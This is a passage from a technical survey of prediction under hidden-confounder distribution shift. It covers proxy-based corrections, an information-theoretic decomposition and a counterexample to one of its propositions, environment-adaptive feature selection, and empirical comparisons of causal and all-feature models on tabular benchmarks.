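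Two hospitals with identical income mixes would give one point instead of two, which isn't enough to determine a line. *Completeness* is the general condition that rules this out. The multi-domain version requires that any function $g$ satisfying $\mathbb{E}[g(U) \mid x, e] = 0$ in every training environment $e$ be zero. The concept version imposes the same condition over all values of the features and the concept. If a non-zero $g$ existed, two different relations between $U$ and the target could produce the same training data. For a $U$ with three values, the multi-domain version needs at least three environments and a proxy with at least three values.

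If $U$ is continuous, no finite number of environments is enough without further assumptions. Tsai and colleagues construct an example in which $U$ is an angle and, for a given $x$, its density in environment $r$ is proportional to $1 + \cos(ru)$. An error in the fitted relation equal to $\cos((k+1)u)$ averages to zero in the first $k$ environments, so it is undetectable in training data from them, but it shifts the prediction by $1/2$ in environment $k+1$. Such an error oscillates quickly when $k$ is large, so they expect the problem to shrink with more environments if the true relation is smooth.

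They compared the multi-domain version with pooled training on three simulated tasks, each with three training environments.

| Task | Pooled predictor (AUROC) | Bridge function | Trained on labelled data from the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.885 | 0.943 |
| 2 | 0.894 | 0.932 | 0.943 |
| 3 | 0.848 | 0.857 | 0.888 |

Another experiment used real chest X-rays, resampled to change the relation between a patient's sex and the absence of abnormal findings. The proxy was the patient's age, and the concept was the text of the radiologist's report, converted to numbers. The concept version recovered much of the accuracy lost to the shift. However, the method needs reports from the new environment, and the labels came from those same reports, so a hospital that had them could probably derive the labels directly. Age is also a doubtful proxy, because it can affect how a chest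 looks on an X-ray, which the assumed graph does not allow.

The multi-domain version barely improved on pooled training. It used two training environments, with $P(U=1)$ at 0.1 and 0.2, and Tsai and colleagues suggest that these may have been too few or too similar, given the noise in the samples. In the cough example, if the line were drawn from two hospitals with these shares of low-income patients, and 90% of patients at the new hospital had low incomes, an error of one percentage point in the cough rate at either training hospital would change the prediction by 4 or 5 points.

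### A mixture of experts

Concepts and multiple labelled environments are hard to come by. Prashant and colleagues need features, target and one discrete proxy from a single training environment. Alternatively, they can do without a proxy if they have labelled data from one environment and unlabelled data from others. They assume that $U$ is discrete. The method has three steps:

1. Train a network to predict the proxy from the features through a bottleneck with one unit for each value of $U$. The first half of the network estimates $P(U \mid X)$ and the second half estimates $P(W \mid U)$.
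2. Train a *mixture of experts*, a set of predictors with one for each value of $U$. The overall prediction is their average, weighted by $P(U \mid X)$.
3. In the new environment, estimate $P'(U)$ from unlabelled features by the same kind of calculation as in label-shift correction, and change the weights accordingly. The experts stay the same.

Training uses no features from the new environment, but the third step requires a batch of them to adjust the predictions. The method therefore falls between domain generalisation and domain adaptation.

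A single proxy does not in general determine $P(W \mid U)$. Prashant and colleagues also assume that, for every value of $U$, some features give that value a probability of at least $\eta > 1/2$. The possible error in $P(U \mid X)$ is then of order $(1-\eta)/(2\eta - 1)$, which is zero when $\eta = 1$. In the cough example with more features, $\eta = 1$ would mean that some patients could be identified with certainty as having low incomes, and others as having higher incomes. The share living in deprived districts would then range from 20% to 90% depending on the features, and these two extremes would be the proxy rates. If the features never identified either income level with more than 90% certainty, the range would be 27% to 83%. An analyst who used those extremes as the proxy rates would estimate that 75% of the new hospital's patients have low incomes, when the true figure is 70%.

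Prashant and colleagues penalise extreme proxy rates to select among the factorisations that fit. The penalty depends only on the most extreme group, so it does not always distinguish between them. For example, if the true rates are 90% and 20%, rates of 90% and 10% get the same penalty and can fit the proxy data equally well. In their simulation, the penalty still raised accuracy from 87.0% to 89.6%.

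The second step has a gap too, because different experts can fit the training data equally well. For a smoker in the training hospital, expert predictions of 0.8 and 0.2 have a weighted average of 0.48, as do predictions of 0.48 and 0.48. At the new hospital, the first pair gives 0.69 and the second gives 0.48. The experts share all their layers except the last, which limits how much they can differ, but the theorem about $P(U \mid X)$ does not show that they are uniquely determined.

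In the simulation with a proxy, pooled training reached 48.4% and the best competing method 52.3%. The bridge-function method reached 48.5%, but it received random noise instead of the environment label it needs. Prashant and colleagues also used American Community Survey data. In the first three tasks of the next table, a group defined by the hidden variable grew from 5% of cases in training to 95% in the test.

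| Target (hidden variable) | Pooled | Best alternative | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment (disability) | 67.0% | 70.2% | 70.9% |
| Public health insurance (age) | 77.6% | 78.0% | 80.9% |
| Commute over 20 minutes (state) | 55.2% | 56.2% | 65.8% |
| Income (state) | 80.5% | 85.6% | 88.3% |
| Same address a year earlier (state) | 75.5% | 75.5% | 75.8% |

The mixture had the highest accuracy on every task, even though some competing methods used the hidden variable during training. But the proxies for age and state in the second and third tasks were synthetic, and the last two tasks used several data sources instead of a proxy. Only the employment task tested real proxies, and there the mixture beat the best alternative by 0.7 points.

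Here is how the data needs compare.

| Method | Training data | Data from the new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering $P(W \mid U)$ with a concept | Features, target, concept, proxy | Features |
| Bridge function with a concept | Features, target, concept, proxy | Features, concept, proxy |
| Bridge function with several environments | Features, target, proxy in each | Features, proxy |
| Mixture of experts | Features, target, proxy (or several sources, one labelled) | Features, at prediction time only |

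### Proxies that cannot distinguish some values of U

*Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that have the same distribution for two or more values of $U$. In the paper's example, an expert inspects drones to judge each manufacturer's quality but cannot tell some manufacturers apart. The paper groups the indistinguishable values of $U$ into *latent equivalent classes*. It requires the training environments to mix these classes in sufficiently different proportions, but does not require completeness for every value of $U$.

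This requirement is weaker, but it still calls for information about whatever affects the target. Suppose low-income patients include people with and without jobs, and 90% of each group live in deprived districts. If both groups cough equally often, merging them does no harm. If those without jobs cough more, a new hospital could have more of them, and therefore more coughing, with no change in the proxy. Rahiminasab and colleagues exclude such cases with a separate assumption and acknowledge that no valid bridge function exists when the variation that matters lies within one class.

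The paper's simulations do not seem to fully satisfy this assumption. In one, the proxy is $\sin(2\pi B U)$ plus noise and the target is $(2U-1)X$. With $B = 1$, the values $U = 0.1$ and $U = 0.4$ give the same proxy distribution, but the slopes on $X$ are $-0.8$ and $-0.2$.

The proposed method also collects proxy measurements for the cases where the proxy's distribution is most uncertain, and adjusts the bridge function using a few labelled cases from the new environment. At the largest shift in that simulation, its mean squared error was 0.40, compared with 1.09 for the method of Tsai and colleagues, 0.73 for a model that used a few target labels without correcting for $U$, and 0.20 for a version with access to all the target data. On census data with a simulated confounder, proxy and target, the errors were 0.132, 0.150, 0.158 and 0.128, in the same order. At the smallest shift, a competing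 method did better on three of the five datasets. Because the new bridge function was adjusted using target labels and that of Tsai and colleagues was not, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain is due to the weaker condition.

### Causal effects in a new environment

The line through the two training hospitals also gives a causal quantity, the cough rate if every patient smoked. At the new hospital, 77.6% of *smokers* live in deprived districts, and the line gives their actual cough rate, 69%. Among *all* patients there, 69% live in deprived districts, and at that share the line gives 62%. This is the cough rate if they all smoked, since $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$. At the first training hospital, the corresponding rate would be 38%. The effect of an intervention can therefore differ between environments even when every mechanism is the same.

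Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues prove the general result. For discrete variables,

$$P'(y \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid E, x)\; P(W \mid E, x)^{\dagger}\; P'(W),$$

where the first two factors are matrices with one column for each training environment $E$, and $\dagger$ denotes a pseudoinverse. The last two factors together give weights for the training environments that make their proxy distributions, among cases with features $x$, add up to the new environment's overall proxy distribution. Applying the same weights to the outcomes gives the effect. In the cough example, the weights are $-0.16$ for the first hospital and $1.16$ for the second.

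The only data this requires from the new environment are proxy measurements. The proxy may itself affect the target, unlike in the method of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues. For every $x$, the rank of the matrix $P(W \mid E, x)$ must be at least the number of values of $U$. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues give a counterexample showing that the effect is not identifiable in general without this condition.

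### If the proxy or another mechanism changes

One objection is that this correction replaces one unverified stability assumption with several others. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues say that their assumptions about concepts and proxies typically cannot be tested. A change in the relation between the proxy and $U$ can also cause errors in the correction, just as a disrupted proxy raises the error of a predictor that uses it as an input.

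Suppose the new hospital's region uses a broader definition of a deprived district, so that 40% of higher-income patients live in one instead of 20%. The next table shows the predictions for smokers when the analyst uses the old rates to correct for income.

| Change at the new hospital | Correct | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income mix only | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| District classification only | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
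| Both | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

The correction does harm when the income mix has not changed, but when the mix has changed a lot, even a correction based on a badly wrong proxy rate is much better than none.

This problem affects methods that use the proxy in the new environment, such as those of Tsai and colleagues and Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues. The methods of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues and of Prashant and colleagues need the proxy only during training, so a later reclassification of districts does not affect them. They depend instead on a stable $P(X \mid U)$, so they would go wrong if smoking became less common among people with low incomes.

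A bad proxy can also do damage during training. In the employment task, Prashant and colleagues used public insurance coverage as one of the proxies for disability. But losing a job can make someone eligible for public insurance, so coverage can depend on the target as well as on disability. Their graph excludes that dependence on the target.

Some violations are detectable. When only the classification of districts changes, the estimated share of low-income patients at the new hospital is half from the proxy but 30% from the share of smokers, so something other than the income mix must have changed. With three or more labelled training hospitals, one can also check whether they lie on one line. Rahiminasab and colleagues propose measuring how many independent directions the proxy distributions span across environments to judge whether the environments are diverse enough.

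None of these checks can detect a change in how the target arises in the new environment. If better housing there lowers the cough rate of low-income smokers from 80% to 50%, the distribution of the features and the proxy is unaffected. The corrected prediction for smokers is still 0.69, while the true rate is 0.45, and the uncorrected 0.48 happens to be closer. Detecting the change requires labelled cases from the new hospital.

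## Adapting the predictor to each environment instead of seeking one invariant rule

The corrections in the previous section estimate how the distribution of the hidden confounder $U$ has changed, or use a proxy to avoid estimating it. Another option is to let the prediction rule depend on the environment, without modelling $U$. Reddy and colleagues claim to prove, using information theory, that when the hidden confounder shifts, good generalisation requires relationships specific to each environment, and invariant ones are not enough.

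### Mutual information

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 95% of the time has 0.29 bits. The *mutual information* of $X$ and $Y$,

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(X,Y)}{P(X)\,P(Y)}\right],$$

is the average number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. It is the same in both directions, and it is zero only if the two are independent. The conditional version $I(X;Y \mid E)$ is the mutual information within each environment, averaged over environments.

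With $E$ for the environment, the same measure gives the size of each kind of shift: $I(Y;E)$ for label shift, $I(X;E)$ for covariate shift, and $I(Y;E \mid X)$ for concept shift, which Mazaheri and colleagues call context sensitivity. Reddy and colleagues call $I(X;E \mid Y)$ *variation*, which is zero if $P(X \mid Y)$ is the same in every environment.

### The decomposition

The information that $X$ and $E$ together carry about $Y$ can be added up in either order:

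$$I(X;Y) + I(Y;E \mid X) = I(Y;E) + I(X;Y \mid E).$$

Rearranging gives one expression for $I(X;Y)$, and swapping $X$ and $Y$ gives another:

$$I(X;Y) = I(X;Y \mid E) + \big[I(Y;E) - I(Y;E \mid X)\big],$$
$$I(X;Y) = I(X;Y \mid E) + \big[I(X;E) - I(X;E \mid Y)\big].$$

The two brackets are therefore always equal. A model usually computes a representation $\Phi$ of the features and then a prediction $\hat{Y}$ from $\Phi$. Both expressions also hold with $\Phi$ in place of $X$, and the prediction loses whatever information about $Y$ it fails to take from $\Phi$. Reddy and colleagues average the two expressions and subtract this loss:

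$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) = I(\Phi;Y \mid E) + \tfrac12\big[I(Y;E) - I(Y;E \mid \Phi)\big] + \tfrac12\big[I(\Phi;E) - I(\Phi;E \mid Y)\big] - I(\Phi;Y \mid \hat{Y}).$$

Reddy and colleagues call the first term *conditional informativeness* and the last one the *residual*. They use the formula to classify methods by the term each one changes. Invariant risk minimisation, for example, tries to reduce variation, and some domain adaptation methods reduce $I(\Phi;E)$ by removing anything from the representation that identifies the environment. Because $I(\Phi;E)$ has a plus sign, they warn that reducing it can lower $I(Y;\hat{Y})$. That can happen, but the formula alone doesn't show it, because one can't change a single term while holding the others fixed.

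### Proposition 4.2 and a counterexample

The controversial step is Proposition 4.2 of the May 2025 preprint. It concerns a hidden confounder $U$ that affects both $X$ and $Y$, where either $X$ causes $Y$ or $Y$ causes $X$. In both cases, according to the proposition, the brackets vanish:

$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) = I(\Phi;Y \mid E) - I(\Phi;Y \mid \hat{Y}).$$

If this were true, only increasing conditional informativeness or reducing the residual could make predictions more informative. Reddy and colleagues cite Prashant and colleagues' mixture of experts as a method that increases conditional informativeness.

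When $X$ causes $Y$, the proof rests on two inequalities. Reddy and colleagues conclude that $I(\Phi;E \mid Y) \ge I(\Phi;E)$ because conditioning on $Y$ opens the collider path $X \to Y \leftarrow U \leftarrow E$. They also conclude that $I(Y;E) \ge I(Y;E \mid \Phi)$ because conditioning on $\Phi$ partly blocks the path from $E$ to $Y$ through $X$. The bracket $I(\Phi;E) - I(\Phi;E \mid Y)$ is then at most zero, and the bracket $I(Y;E) - I(Y;E \mid \Phi)$ is at least zero. Since the brackets are equal, both must be zero.

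That last step is valid, but it should raise suspicion. With $\Phi = X$, the two inequalities together force $I(X;Y) = I(X;Y \mid E)$, so pooling environments could never change how informative the features are. A small example shows that this is false:

- $E$ is a fair coin, and $U = E$.
- $X$ copies $U$, except that it flips the value in 10% of cases.
- $Y$ copies either $X$ or $U$, with equal chance.

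$X$ and $Y$ agree in 95% of cases, so in the pooled data $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$ from 1 bit to 0.29 bits, and $I(X;Y) = 0.71$. In the environment with $U = 1$, $Y$ is 1 in 95% of cases, so its uncertainty is only 0.29 bits before $X$ is known. $Y$ is always 1 when $X$ is 1, but when $X$ is 0, which happens in 10% of cases, $Y$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a full bit remains. On average, $X$ reduces the uncertainty from 0.29 to 0.10 bits. The other environment is the same with 0 and 1 swapped, so $I(X;Y \mid E) = 0.19$.

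If the model predicts $\hat{Y} = X$, the residual is zero and the proposition equates 0.71 with 0.19, but the complete decomposition gives the right answer.

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| $I(Y;E)$, label shift | 0.714 |
| $I(Y;E \mid X)$, concept shift | 0.186 |
| $I(X;E)$, covariate shift | 0.531 |
| $I(X;E \mid Y)$, variation | 0.004 |

Both brackets are 0.527, the difference between 0.714 and 0.186 bits of information about the target. The inequality about the collider fails. Conditioning on $Y$ opens a path between $X$ and $E$, but they were already linked through $U$. Since $Y$ nearly reveals $U$, and with it the environment, $X$ can add little information about the environment. A graph shows which variables can be dependent, but generally not whether conditioning strengthens or weakens a dependence.

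The failure also occurs outside the coin example. If the mean of $U$ in the example model is normally distributed across environments with variance 1, then $C$ carries 1.29 bits about $Y$ in the pooled data and exactly 1 bit within an environment.

The equality can also fail in the other direction. In the earlier example of a reversed sign, $Y = C - 3U + N_Y$ and $U$ is constant within each environment. If $U$ is normally distributed across environments with variance $1/2$, the two slopes cancel, so $C$ carries no information about $Y$ in the pooled data, although it carries half a bit within every environment.

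Reddy and colleagues' estimates from real data cannot support the proposition either, because they violate the identity itself. For food stamps, the two brackets are about $-2.09$ and $-0.02$.

The equality is still in the version published at a conference in 2026. The same team's slides for that version, *When Shifts Happen* (Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues; Reddy also publishes as Abbavaram), present it as a theorem and derive it from the same inequalities. In the published abstract, Reddy and colleagues still claim to prove that generalisation requires environment-specific relationships.

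A follow-up paper, *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026), also draws on it. The paper argues that boosting, which adds up many small models that each correct the errors of the previous ones, handles hidden-confounder shift well because it implicitly finds suitable environments and predicts well within them. That may be right, but the paper's slides start from the same equality, so any step that relies on that equality needs a new proof.

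### What knowing the environment is worth

The decomposition remains true, because it follows from the definitions as long as $\hat{Y}$ is computed from $\Phi$. The order-of-addition identity also supports a weaker version of the conclusion. Someone who knows the environment as well as the features has

$$I(X,E;Y) - I(X;Y) = I(Y;E \mid X)$$

more bits of information about the target. The value of knowing the environment is therefore exactly the concept shift. In the coin example it raises the information from 0.71 to 0.90 bits. In the example model with varying means, it lowers the average risk of the best rule based on $C$ from 1.67 to 1.5. If there is no concept shift, there is nothing to gain.

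This supports using information about the environment, not avoiding pooled training. The predictor in the proposition uses only $X$, so $I(Y;\hat{Y})$ cannot exceed $I(X;Y)$. A pooled predictor that outputs the correct probabilities $P(Y \mid X)$ already reaches that maximum, so no other predictor that uses only $X$ can do better on the objective that Reddy and colleagues chose.

Reddy and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of the objective, which is that high mutual information with the target does not guarantee accuracy. A classifier that gives the wrong answer to every yes-or-no question can have a full bit of mutual information with the target and an accuracy of 0%. A predictor can fail in the same way if a relation it relies on reverses in a new environment.

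### Adding informative features

Some features $X_I$ neither cause the target nor result from it, but still help to predict it when $X$ and the environment are known. Proxies for $U$ are the main example. According to Proposition 4.3, adding such features increases conditional informativeness, covariate shift and variation, and reduces concept shift.

In the example model with varying means, adding the proxy $P$ to $C$ does all of this.

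| | $C$ | $C$ and $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional informativeness | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Covariate shift | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Variation | 0 | 0.035 |
| Concept shift | 0.076 | 0.035 |

The increase in conditional informativeness follows from the definition of an informative feature. Adding a feature can't reduce covariate shift or variation, because the larger set of features contains at least as much information about the environment. The reduction in concept shift is the useful result, but it isn't guaranteed. Its proof relies on the claim that knowing the environment makes the new feature less informative about the target, which Reddy and colleagues justify on the grounds that conditioning "usually" reduces mutual information.

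For an exception, suppose $U$ has two parts, $a$ and $b$, each a fair coin flip. They are always equal in one environment, which supplies three quarters of the data, and always differ in the other. $X$ equals $a$, but is flipped 10% of the time. $Y$ takes the value of $X$ or $a$ with equal probability, and the new feature equals $b$. Only the distribution of $U$ differs between the environments, so this is hidden-confounder shift.

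Without the new feature there is no concept shift, because $X$ and $Y$ have the same joint distribution in both environments. Adding it raises concept shift to 0.15 bits, because it indicates the value of $a$ in one environment and the opposite value in the other. A predictor trained on the pooled data will learn the relationship that holds in the majority. Vacant shops in an area might be such a feature if they cluster in poor districts in most states and in expensive districts in the others.

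### Describing an environment that has no labels

A model that learned one rule for each training state has no rule for a new state. To adapt, it needs a description of the environment that an analyst can compute without labels, such as the averages and variances of the features. In the simulation of Reddy and colleagues, such statistics were enough to recover the rising line. Both methods below use these statistics, so the methods need a batch of cases from the new environment and belong to domain adaptation.

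*Contextual prediction* adds the description $u_e$ to the inputs. Zuo and Wang use a linear version, with $W$ for the features:

$$\hat{y} = a + \beta^\top W + \gamma^\top u_e + W^\top B\,u_e.$$

The matrix $B$ lets each feature's coefficient vary with each component of the description. In the example model, the best rule when the mean of $U$ shifts is $1.5c + m/2$. Since the average of $C$ equals $m$, this rule is a contextual predictor with $\gamma = 1/2$ and $B = 0$.

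Shifts in the variance of $U$ are harder. The best slope on $C$ is $2 - 1/\mathrm{Var}(C)$, which is nonlinear in $\mathrm{Var}(C)$, but the linear version can only fit a straight line. If $U$ has variance 0 in one training environment and 1 in another, $C$ has variance 1 and 2, and the best slopes are 1 and 1.5. A line through these two points gives a best slope of 3 when $U$ has variance 4, but the correct value is 1.8. The risk there is 9.0, compared with 2.9 for the pooled rule $\frac43 c$, which doesn't adapt.

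### Environment-adaptive covariate selection

Zuo and Wang propose a more restricted form of adaptation, in which only the choice of features depends on the environment. The procedure is:

1. For each candidate subset of the features, fit one predictor to the pooled training data. These predictors never change afterwards.
2. For each training environment, compute the description $u_e$ from the features alone, and use the labels to measure the risk of every predictor there.
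3. Train a *gate*, such as a small decision tree, that takes $u_e$ and returns a weight for each subset. The gate minimises the weighted risk, averaged over the training environments.
4. In the new environment, compute $u_e$ from unlabelled cases. Then use the predictor with the largest weight, or the weighted average of all of them.

Confusing two nearly equal subsets carries little penalty because the method trains on the risks, not just on which subset came first. The method doesn't require knowing which features are causes, but an analyst who does know can require every subset to include a particular cause. This helped in simulations with noisy targets and few training environments or few cases in each. However, it can do harm if a hidden cause is correlated with the required one, because the pooled coefficient then partly reflects the hidden cause.

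With many features, fitting a predictor for every subset becomes impractical. A continuous version instead uses a single predictor, which multiplies each feature by a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on $u_e$.

The gate learns from whole environments rather than individual cases, and there may be few environments. Zuo and Wang bound how much worse the learned gate can be than the best available one, assuming that training and test environments are drawn at random from the same distribution. At 95% confidence, one term of the bound is $2B\sqrt{\log(20)/(2m)}$, where $m$ is now the number of training environments and $B$ is the largest possible loss. With the nine training regions of the food-stamp task, this term alone is $0.82B$, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

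### The two methods in a simulation

Zuo and Wang compared the methods on their linear example, where the hidden cause is $C_1$, the recorded cause is $C_2$ and the proxy is $X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X$. Each environment either shifted the mean of $C_1$ by up to 4 or added noise with a standard deviation of up to 4 to $C_2$ or $X$. They used 20 training environments of each type, with 100 cases per environment.

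Always using $C_2$ alone gave a mean squared error of 3.38, and always using both features gave 2.29. With these training environments, the pooled coefficient on $X$ is about 0.46, and dropping $X$ lowers the error when the added noise has a standard deviation above roughly 2. The adaptive selection gave an error of 2.11, close to the 2.09 or so that perfect choices between the two rules would give.

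The contextual predictor did better still, with 1.81, because it could gradually reduce the proxy's weight as the noise increased. This advantage disappeared in less favourable conditions.

| Setting | Adaptive selection | Contextual prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.11 | 1.81 |
| 4 irrelevant features added | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 5 irrelevant features added | 2.14 | 2.35 |
| 8 irrelevant features added | 2.15 | 3.02 |
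| Training shifts only up to 2.4 | 2.08 | 2.14 |
| Training shifts only up to 2 | 2.11 | 2.36 |
| No shifts in training | 2.42 | 3.45 |

Irrelevant features hurt the contextual predictor because it has to learn how their coefficients vary. The description consisted of the standard deviation of each feature and a partial correlation for each pair. With two features the formula has 12 coefficients, and with five more it has 232, but there are still only 60 training environments. A penalty on large coefficients, tuned by cross-validation, did not prevent the damage.

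The results for weaker training shifts reflect extrapolation, as in the example with a slope of 3. Adaptive selection can only choose or average rules fitted to the pooled data, so an unfamiliar environment can't move it far from all of them. It still needs some disrupted proxies in its training data. When the training environments had no shifts, its error equalled that of always using both features.

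Adaptive selection can also be worse than not adapting. When the noise in the training targets was ten times as large and there were only five environments of each type, its error was 2.80, compared with 2.49 for always keeping the proxy.

### Bike rentals and incomes

Zuo and Wang also tested both methods on hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They treated each of 730 days as an environment. The features were temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, and their means, standard deviations and partial correlations described each day. Zuo and Wang divided the days into five consecutive blocks and held out each block in turn.

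| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Contextual prediction | 30.37 |
| Adaptive selection | 33.78 |
| Least squares | 35.08 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 |

Invariant causal prediction found no invariant subset in any of the five runs, so it predicted the same value for every hour. Compared with least squares, adaptive selection reduced the error by 4% and contextual prediction by 13%. The data favour the contextual predictor because they have only four features and cover hundreds of days. The term $\gamma^\top u_e$ also lets it use the day's average weather as a predictor, which can help even if the coefficients don't change. An hour at 15 degrees, for example, may attract more cyclists on a mild spring day than on a summer day that began cold. The experiment doesn't separate this benefit from that of adapting the coefficients.

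The second dataset contained 1.66 million census records from 2018, divided into 51 environments (the US states and Puerto Rico). The task was to predict the logarithm of a person's income from 590 columns, most of them indicators for categories such as occupation. Zuo and Wang used the continuous version of their method, with a neural network to learn the description of each environment.

The errors were 0.6134 for contextual prediction, 0.6140 for adaptive selection, 0.6153 for anchor regression and 0.6165 for least squares. These differences are much smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.02 between the five groups of held-out states, so the four methods nearly tied.

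When Zuo and Wang replaced the learned description with a simpler one, consisting of the means, standard deviations and category shares of the features, the error of adaptive selection barely changed, at 0.6152. The error of contextual prediction nearly doubled to 1.1792, mostly because of Alaska, whose description lay far outside the range of the training states. The contextual predictor's error in Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for adaptive selection and 0.78 for least squares, which does not adapt to the state.

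### Different shifts, identical features

Contextual prediction and adaptive selection share a limit that more training environments would not remove. An earlier section showed that adding noise of variance $w$ to the hidden cause $C_1$ produces the same feature data as adding it to the proxy $X$, but the two cases require opposite choices when $w$ is large. The contextual predictor receives the same description in both cases, so it must give the same coefficients.

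Shifts in the mean have the same problem. Raising the mean of $C_1$ by $\delta$ and adding $\delta$ to every value of $X$ both raise average $X$ by $\delta$, but only the first changes the target. When Zuo and Wang simulated both pairs of shifts, adaptive selection had an error between those of the two fixed rules.

They generalise this to linear models in which environments shift means or add independent noise but leave the equation for the target unchanged. An intervention's *trace* is the change it causes in the means or covariances of the recorded features. If interventions with the same trace always have the same effect on the target's mean and its covariances with the features, then the means and covariances of the features determine which subset is best. An intervention on a recorded feature changes that feature directly, so this condition can fail only because of interventions on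 hidden causes, whose traces appear only in the recorded features they affect.

A second feature driven by the hidden cause can separate the two kinds of noise. Suppose the data also include $X_2 = C_1 + \varepsilon_2$, where $\varepsilon_2$ is independent noise of variance 1, and let $w = 4$.

| | Noise on $C_1$ | Noise on $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of $X$ | 7 | 7 |
| Variance of $X_2$ | 6 | 2 |
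| Covariance of $X$ and $X_2$ | 5 | 1 |
| Best weight on $X + C_2$ as an estimate of $C_1$ | $5/6$ | $1/6$ |

If both cases are equally likely and nothing distinguishes them, the best weight is $1/2$, with a risk of 2.5. If $X_2$ is used only to identify the case, choosing between the two earlier fixed rules lowers the average risk to 2.25. Changing the weight to $5/6$ or $1/6$, depending on the case, lowers it to 1.83, because contextual prediction isn't limited to those two rules.

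Adding noise to $X_2$ as well as $X$ would not bring the ambiguity back if the two noises are independent. They could raise the variances to 7 and 6, but the covariance would stay at 1. Comparing means is less reliable, because two separate recording errors that both happen to equal $\delta$ look exactly like a rise of $\delta$ in the mean of $C_1$. If one error affects both features, for instance because the counts of vacant shops and of people in the food bank queue come from the same faulty survey, even the covariance can rise as if hardship had become more variable.

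## Evidence from real datasets

Causal features have the lowest worst-case error when environments can strongly disturb everything except the target's own mechanism. When a hidden confounder shifts, adding proxies and effects of the target helps in most of the worked examples. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) used real data to compare models trained on every recorded feature with models trained only on causes of the target. Their 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen come from TableShift, the benchmark by Gardner and colleagues that includes the food-stamp task.

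### How Nastl and Hardt sorted the features

Nobody knows the true causal graph for data like these. Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner, then sorted features into groups:

- *Causal* features almost certainly affect the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects them.
- *Arguably causal* features include all the causal ones, plus features that may both affect the target and respond to it, and features that plausibly affect it.
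- *Anti-causal* features are almost certainly effects of the target, and it is hard to argue that they influence it.

One task is to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, with environments defined by the person's preferred race. The four causal features are education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The arguably causal group adds obesity, diet, alcohol, exercise and current smoking, among others, because these affect the risk of diabetes but people also change their habits after a diagnosis. The anti-causal group includes high blood pressure, high cholesterol, stroke and current health insurance.

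Some of these choices are debatable. Nastl and Hardt classify insurance as an effect because diabetes is expensive to treat, but an insured person is also more likely to see a doctor who can diagnose it. They acknowledge that the groups only approximate the true causes and that hidden variables may confound the causal features.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
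| Food stamps | 28 | 25 | 12 | none |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for robustness or domain generalisation. They tuned each method using only data from the training environments, then measured its accuracy on new cases from those environments and from the held-out one. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results.

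### All features did at least as well

| Result | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| All features had the highest accuracy in both training and new environments, within the margin of error | 16 of 16 |
| Arguably causal features did at least as well as causal ones, within the margin of error | 16 of 16 |
| Models with only causal features mostly predicted the more common label | 7 of 16 |
| Models with all features lost significantly less accuracy in the new environment than models with causal features | 7 of 16 |
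| Adding anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment | 5 of 5 |
| Special causal methods did no better than standard models with arguably causal features | 8 of 8 |

The last two rows have smaller totals because only five tasks had anti-causal features and only eight had enough training environments for the causal methods, which included IRM and V-REx.

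Algorithms that search for the causes did not help either. Invariant causal prediction returned at least one cause in only one of six tasks. Another algorithm, PC, classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although the causation probably runs the other way.

In all five tasks, the anti-causal features alone predicted no better than a constant in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Adding them to the causes still helped. Nastl and Hardt find this astounding, but a feature that doesn't improve accuracy alone can do so in combination with others, because accuracy depends only on which label a model gives the higher probability. High blood pressure might raise the probability of diabetes from 13% to 25% without changing the best guess, but together with obesity and age it could push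 the probability past 50%.

Using all the features also generally works better in the example model. With $C$, $P$ and $A$, the best rule in training is $(4C + P + 4A)/7$. If the mean of $U$ rises by $m$, this rule's risk is $4/7 + m^2/49$, compared with $2 + m^2$ for the causal predictor. A recording error that adds $d$ to $A$ raises the full rule's risk by $16d^2/49$, so the causal predictor becomes better only when $d$ exceeds about 2.1, or 0.8 standard deviations of $A$. One would therefore expect Nastl and Hardt's results if hidden confounders shifted while the other features remained fairly reliable, or if the shifts were small. In their simulations, causal features had the best accuracy in new environments only after a strong shift.

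### What a drop in accuracy measures

Nastl and Hardt call the difference in accuracy between the training and new environments the *shift gap*. A model that gives everyone the same answer has a gap equal to the change in how common that answer is, so a small gap does not by itself show a stable relation. For the seven tasks where causal-only models mostly gave everyone the same answer, the gap largely reflects label frequencies.

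Reddy and colleagues later trained models on several of the same tasks. Their tuned results, averaged over five runs, show how large this effect can be.

| Task | Neural network, training → new | IRM, training → new |
|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | 84.7% → 82.0% | 80.9% → 78.0% |
| Income | 82.9% → 81.5% | 67.9% → 60.2% |
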